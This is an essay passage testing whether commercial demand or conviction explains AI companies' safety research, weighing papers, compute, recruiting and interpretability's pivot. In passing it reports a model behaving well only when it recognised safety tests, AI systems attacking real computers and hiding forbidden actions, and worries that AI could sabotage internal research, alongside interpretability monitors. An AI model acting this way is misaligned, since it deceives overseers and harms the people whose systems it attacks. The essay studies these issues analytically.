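No AI company has published a forecast of that kind about its own safety team, so for now any test has to rely on what the companies have already done. A correct prediction is weaker evidence in such a test, because anyone who derives it today already knows much of the record. It should therefore count as a point for the commercial-demand explanation only if leaders who funded the research out of conviction would probably have acted differently.

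The table sets out five predictions. The predictions about visibility and low cost apply wherever a company profits by impressing officials, customers, investors or recruits. Those about applicants and the value of labour concern recruiting and retention. The last, about how soon research should be useful, applies to every channel.

| If indirect payoffs explain the research | Evidence against it | Score so far |
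|---|---|---|
| Companies favour safety research that outsiders can see | Large sums spent on long-horizon research that stays secret | No points |
| They buy the cheapest research that impresses people | Teams much bigger than anyone outside would notice | One point at OpenAI, unknown elsewhere |
| Companies with few safety-motivated applicants have small teams | A big team at a company that recruits by pay | Half a point |
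| Teams kept for recruiting shrink as AI does more of the research | Steady spending on the team after hiring has fallen | Too early to score |
| Teams stay with research that impresses people, or move to work that customers pay for | A move to plainer work that no customer buys | Half a point against |

### Research that outsiders can see

A company that funds safety research for its reputation wastes money on any research outsiders never hear about. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety research companies and universities published. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help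 identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and split credit for joint papers by each institution's share of the authors. By this count, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

Other researchers had cited the average company paper on generative AI 78 times and the average university paper 22 times. Strauss and colleagues think applied alignment research helped bring Anthropic and OpenAI to prominence.

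But the companies' choice of subjects doesn't look like an attempt to please the general public. Most of their safety work was on aligning or testing models, usually before release. Only 4% of their papers covered high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% at the universities. The companies produced nine papers on medical uses and eight on misinformation, while the universities produced 53 on each. Neither group published a paper on addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them, though a company that wanted voters to like it would surely have started with subjects like these.

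Supporters of the reputation argument could reply that papers on such subjects would describe faults in the companies' own products, and that people suing the companies could quote them in court. Strauss and colleagues believe companies have economic and reputational reasons to play these problems down. That is plausible, but if concern for reputation explains both what companies publish and what they keep quiet about, the prediction is a much weaker test of the argument. Strauss and colleagues also blame the gaps partly on a preoccupation with existential risk, which fits the view that the leaders' convictions drive the research.

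Publication rules are a sharper test of the explanation. Companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, and the drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, perhaps partly because it was keeping papers from competitors. That secrecy protects ideas that rivals could copy. A company that also cared about its reputation would allow most safety papers and block the embarrassing ones. One employee told the Financial Times in 2025 that DeepMind had blocked research suggesting that its own model, Gemini, was less capable or less safe than rival models. Leaders who cared only about safety would have wanted people to know, so the decision fits a concern for reputation better than a conviction about safety. However, the Gemini claim is one person's account of one paper, and the same employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses because it might look like retaliation.

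Anthropic's policy is harder to interpret. In 2023 the company said it generally didn't publish its work on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. Withholding that work also keeps it from competitors. A company that publishes its safety research and little else will look devoted to safety, whatever its reason for withholding the rest.

The larger problem is that counting published papers can't show whether companies prefer visible research, because all published papers are visible. Answering that question would require a record of the research they did but never published. Computing power is a rough substitute for that record. Anthropic estimated that safety accounted for about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If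 safety research took 6% of the computing and produced 16% of the papers, it would yield about three times as many papers per unit of computing as other research.

The comparison is weak evidence of a preference for publicity, because the 16% covers five companies up to early 2025 and the 6% covers one company in July 2026. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Safety researchers could therefore publish more per chip even if nobody cared about publicity.

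### The cheapest research that would do

A company that funds safety research for its reputation should spend money where people will notice, such as on a famous scientist or a striking announcement, and save it elsewhere. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team fits this well. OpenAI publicly promised the team computing power, and outsiders couldn't see how little of it the team received. Leaders who strongly believed in the research would probably have provided more, so this gives the commercial explanation some support. However, the shortfall hurt OpenAI's reputation once people who knew the team's work talked to reporters.

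To apply the same test to Anthropic, we need to estimate how much research it takes to build a reputation, which may not be much. Strauss and colleagues credited Anthropic with the equivalent of only 62 papers in just over five years, but other researchers cited each one 131 times on average. If a handful of famous papers produced most of the reputation, the rest of the research needs another explanation.

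But nobody knows beforehand which paper will become famous. Suppose one in ten does, and a company wants a 90% chance of at least one famous paper each year. It needs to publish 22 papers a year, because the chance that none of them becomes famous is 0.9²², or about 10%. If two researchers produce one paper a year, that takes a team of 44. Reputation alone would therefore nearly account for a team of 50, but not for one of 200. These figures are invented, and the companies don't regularly publish the real ones. Anthropic's 6% can't be used instead, because it covers all safety work, not only long-horizon research.

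Anthropic also has other ways to show that it is careful. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic by listing steps the company had taken in the past year that he called very costly commercially and good for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the list, which includes strict biology safeguards, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a 5% contribution of stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei pointed out that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

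Amodei's summary doesn't mention long-horizon research. If the steps he did list had already convinced people that Anthropic was careful, an interpretability team would have added little to its reputation, and a company interested only in reputation could have let the team shrink. The omission is therefore slight evidence against the commercial explanation. It would be stronger evidence if Amodei had been listing everything Anthropic does for safety, but he was defending recent decisions, and the team was already several years old.

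### xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

If safety research pays off through recruiting, we would expect companies to fund it when many of the people they want to hire care about safety. We would expect small safety teams, or none, at companies that attract staff mainly with money or hire where few applicants worry about AI.

The companies' record fits the explanation. Anthropic hired its early staff largely from the AI safety community, and OpenAI and DeepMind also attracted people from it. All three built teams for long-horizon safety research. Meta, which made very large pay offers in 2025, has never been known for such research. DeepSeek has hired many young graduates of Chinese universities, far from the safety community in California and Britain. Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, seems to appeal mostly to people who want to work fast with many chips. DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral all received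 failing grades from the Future of Life Institute.

If three of these seven companies have many safety-motivated applicants, three have substantial long-horizon teams, and the two traits are unrelated, the chance that they are the same three companies is 1 in 35. A match would be decent evidence if someone had classified the applicants without knowing which companies had teams, but here the classification came afterwards and relies on general impressions. A failing grade also doesn't show how many researchers a company has. Strauss and colleagues can't supply that number, because they left out xAI and the Chinese developers and acknowledged that they probably undercounted Meta's work.

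Meta shows that research can appeal to a company's applicants without being about safety. In 2013 it set up a laboratory for basic AI research and attracted good scientists by letting them publish freely. The laboratory's first director, Yann LeCun, dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity. A company recruiting scientists who agreed with him had no reason to offer them safety research.

The same example shows why the correlation is weak evidence. LeCun's opinions could explain both what Meta researched and who applied. The causation may also run from the team to the applicants, since people motivated by safety have little reason to apply to a company without serious safety research. Managers at such a company may then see few applicants who care about safety and conclude that candidates in general don't.

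xAI is the most useful case for separating recruiting from conviction. Musk has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. If founders' fears determined how much safety research a company does, xAI ought to do a lot. Its poor record fits the recruiting explanation better, which is why this prediction earns half a point. It doesn't earn a whole one because Musk may simply have had a different idea of what makes AI safe. He said in 2023 that a "maximally curious" AI would find humanity too interesting to destroy, and anyone who believes that may see little need for an interpretability team.

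Chinese developers may also have less need to do safety research themselves, because they can use what state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory publish. If so, DeepSeek's lack of a well-known safety team is due more to the supply of outside research than to its applicants.

Meta may yet provide a better test, because its hiring from rivals in 2025 changed its staff but not its chief executive. If safety research depends on which staff a company wants to keep, Meta should start a substantial long-horizon programme within a few years. If it depends on the leader's beliefs, little should change until Mark Zuckerberg changes his mind or leaves.

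### When AI does more of the research

A team that exists to attract researchers should lose value as AI takes over their work, and Anthropic has begun to measure how far this has gone. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company published the figure in September 2026, along with ways of tracking the pace of AI development. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work it led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as IT之家 reported. By then Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Claude also did the grading, using about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic had drawn from internal records, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, though the upward trend is hardly in doubt.

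Whether this makes recruits less valuable depends on how people and AI work together. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Each is worth more when there is more of the other, because testing ideas takes computing power.

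Suppose AI makes total labour four times as large while computing power stays the same. One more unit of labour then adds 4^−0.45, or about 54%, of the progress it used to add. If a new recruit still supplies one unit, recruiting has lost nearly half its value. But if each researcher, by directing AI systems, now supplies four units, a recruit is worth about 2.1 times as much as before. If computing power also quadruples, each unit of labour adds as much progress as it did at the start, so that recruit is worth four times as much.

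The prediction that safety teams will shrink therefore holds only once AI replaces researchers instead of making each of them more productive. A task that Claude leads and a person supervises could be a step towards either outcome. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy more computing for them, so the later cases in the example may be closer to the present. That would explain why Anthropic still had its interpretability team in December 2026, even if recruiting was the only reason for the team. In any case, six months would be a short time to close a team.

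Hiring and research budgets over the next few years should provide a further test. Suppose that by the end of 2028 a company is hiring half as many engineers and researchers outside its safety teams as in 2026, for reasons other than a shortage of money. If its long-horizon research has kept its share of the research budget over those two years, recruiting was probably not the main reason for funding it. If that share has also halved, the recruiting explanation becomes much more plausible, unless the research had stopped producing useful findings. The share should be measured in money and computing power rather than staff, because AI can do safety research too. A company may replace fifty people with ten and a lot of computing power without losing interest in the subject.

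Anthropic has already lost much of the goodwill it had in Washington. If it had kept its interpretability team mainly to please the American government, it should have started cutting the team. There is no sign that it did, though managers might be waiting for a friendlier administration.

### Why interpretability moved to shorter-term work

In the year before Lindsey's update of December 2026, the interpretability team moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that should help within 18 months. Commercial pressure could explain this change, but so could scientific difficulty or urgent concern about AI's dangers.

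Difficulty has the best documentation, mostly from Google DeepMind, where a similar team announced a similar change a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains how the team he leads decided on the change. It had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features. For months the researchers improved their scores without learning much. When they then tried the technique on practical tasks, it was good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but much simpler methods worked better when they already knew which concept they were looking for.

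Nanda was also impressed by an experiment at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not misbehaved in some of the company's safety tests, but only because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers told the model in one prompt that it was being tested and in another that it was talking to a real user, and compared its internal activity in the two cases. When they subtracted the difference, the model mostly stopped treating the tests as tests, and they could measure its behaviour again. Nanda concluded that this very simple method had worked where years of ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless. According to Lindsey, Anthropic has also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

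Lindsey's other reasons are about danger. Safety staff often check a model by reading its answers and its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, so this check may catch less. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Someone has to find out why, and looking inside the model is a natural way to do that.

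Some of this work has commercial value. Anthropic runs monitors based on interpretability tools on its production models, although Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The team also helps explain incidents to the public, which can limit damage to the company's reputation. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that companies avoid AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work partly because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. Better interpretability could open those markets. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, about an acquisition or a partnership.

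Pressure from investors before the share sale is a less convincing reason. By May 2026, five months before the prospectus appeared, Anthropic's web page about the team described a move from mapping mechanisms towards studying real models. Google has been a public company since 2004, so its team can't have changed course to prepare for a share sale. Some critics argue that frontier companies have to maximize profit because whoever pays for the chips could take them elsewhere. That pressure should have been fairly weak at Anthropic in 2026, given its cash reserves and its founders' voting power.

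The change is evidence against the view that the team exists to impress recruits. Trying to fully understand an artificial mind is exciting and can attract people whether or not it works. Subtracting one set of numbers from another is much less exciting. If the companies valued the research for its appeal to recruits, both should have kept the ambitious work, and DeepMind would hardly have wanted a team leader to call it useless in public. The change counts only half a point against the commercial explanation, because safety-motivated recruits also want to do something useful, and the new work may still find customers.

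Other evidence could help distinguish the three reasons. If commercial pressure was behind the change, product managers probably had a say in the new projects, and the team dropped some long-term work that was going well. If difficulty was the reason, the abandoned projects had mostly failed practical tests, and university groups with nothing to sell should be making the same move. A breakthrough should also bring the companies back to reverse-engineering. If urgency was the reason, the team's share of people and computing should have grown. The team should also return to long-term research if the frontier companies agree to slow down and researchers have more time. Amodei has called for such an agreement, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures, including how it divides its computing, to shift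 if one came about.

The present evidence suggests that difficulty ended the old programme at DeepMind and that urgency explains much of what Anthropic's team chose to do next. Companies also have a commercial reason, unrelated to reputation, to do interpretability research. A company whose AI does a quarter of its research needs to know whether that AI is sabotaging the work. Nolan quotes the prospectus as warning that misaligned behaviour in internal use could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Interpretability that prevents this protects the company's own production, even if no recruit, official or customer hears of it.

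### Records that would help most

Budgets would be the most useful evidence if they separated long-horizon research from other safety work. A single week's figure of 6% shows nothing about motive, but quarterly figures over several years would show whether spending rose and fell with hiring, revenue or accidents. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators will monitor measurements like these, so they could publish quarterly figures without revealing what any researcher earns.

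Meeting minutes and budget papers would show what managers expected when they approved money for safety research. The most useful ones would record a choice, such as whether to hire ten more interpretability researchers or pay one engineer a large bonus, and the reasons people gave at the time. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes. But boards seldom discuss a single research team, so lower-level managers' papers would probably reveal more.

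Exit interviews could test whether safety research helps a company keep its staff, if the company separates the answers of product staff from those of safety researchers. People who are leaving tend to be polite and may want a reference, so a change in the answers after an event such as the end of Anthropic's promise to pause would be more informative than the answers themselves. Notes on why candidates turned down job offers would provide a similar test for recruiting. Companies presumably keep both kinds of record and could let an outside researcher study them with the names removed.

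Court documents are the most likely of these records to become public, because companies don't choose when to release them. OpenAI published Sutskever's 2016 email about openness and recruiting while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk. But each side picks the passages that help it, and most lawsuits have nothing to do with research budgets. If a shareholder sued a company for wasting money on safety research, the case would bring out the records needed to test the explanation. The managers would then have a strong reason to testify that the research had been good for business all along, so emails they wrote before the lawsuit would be better evidence than their testimony.
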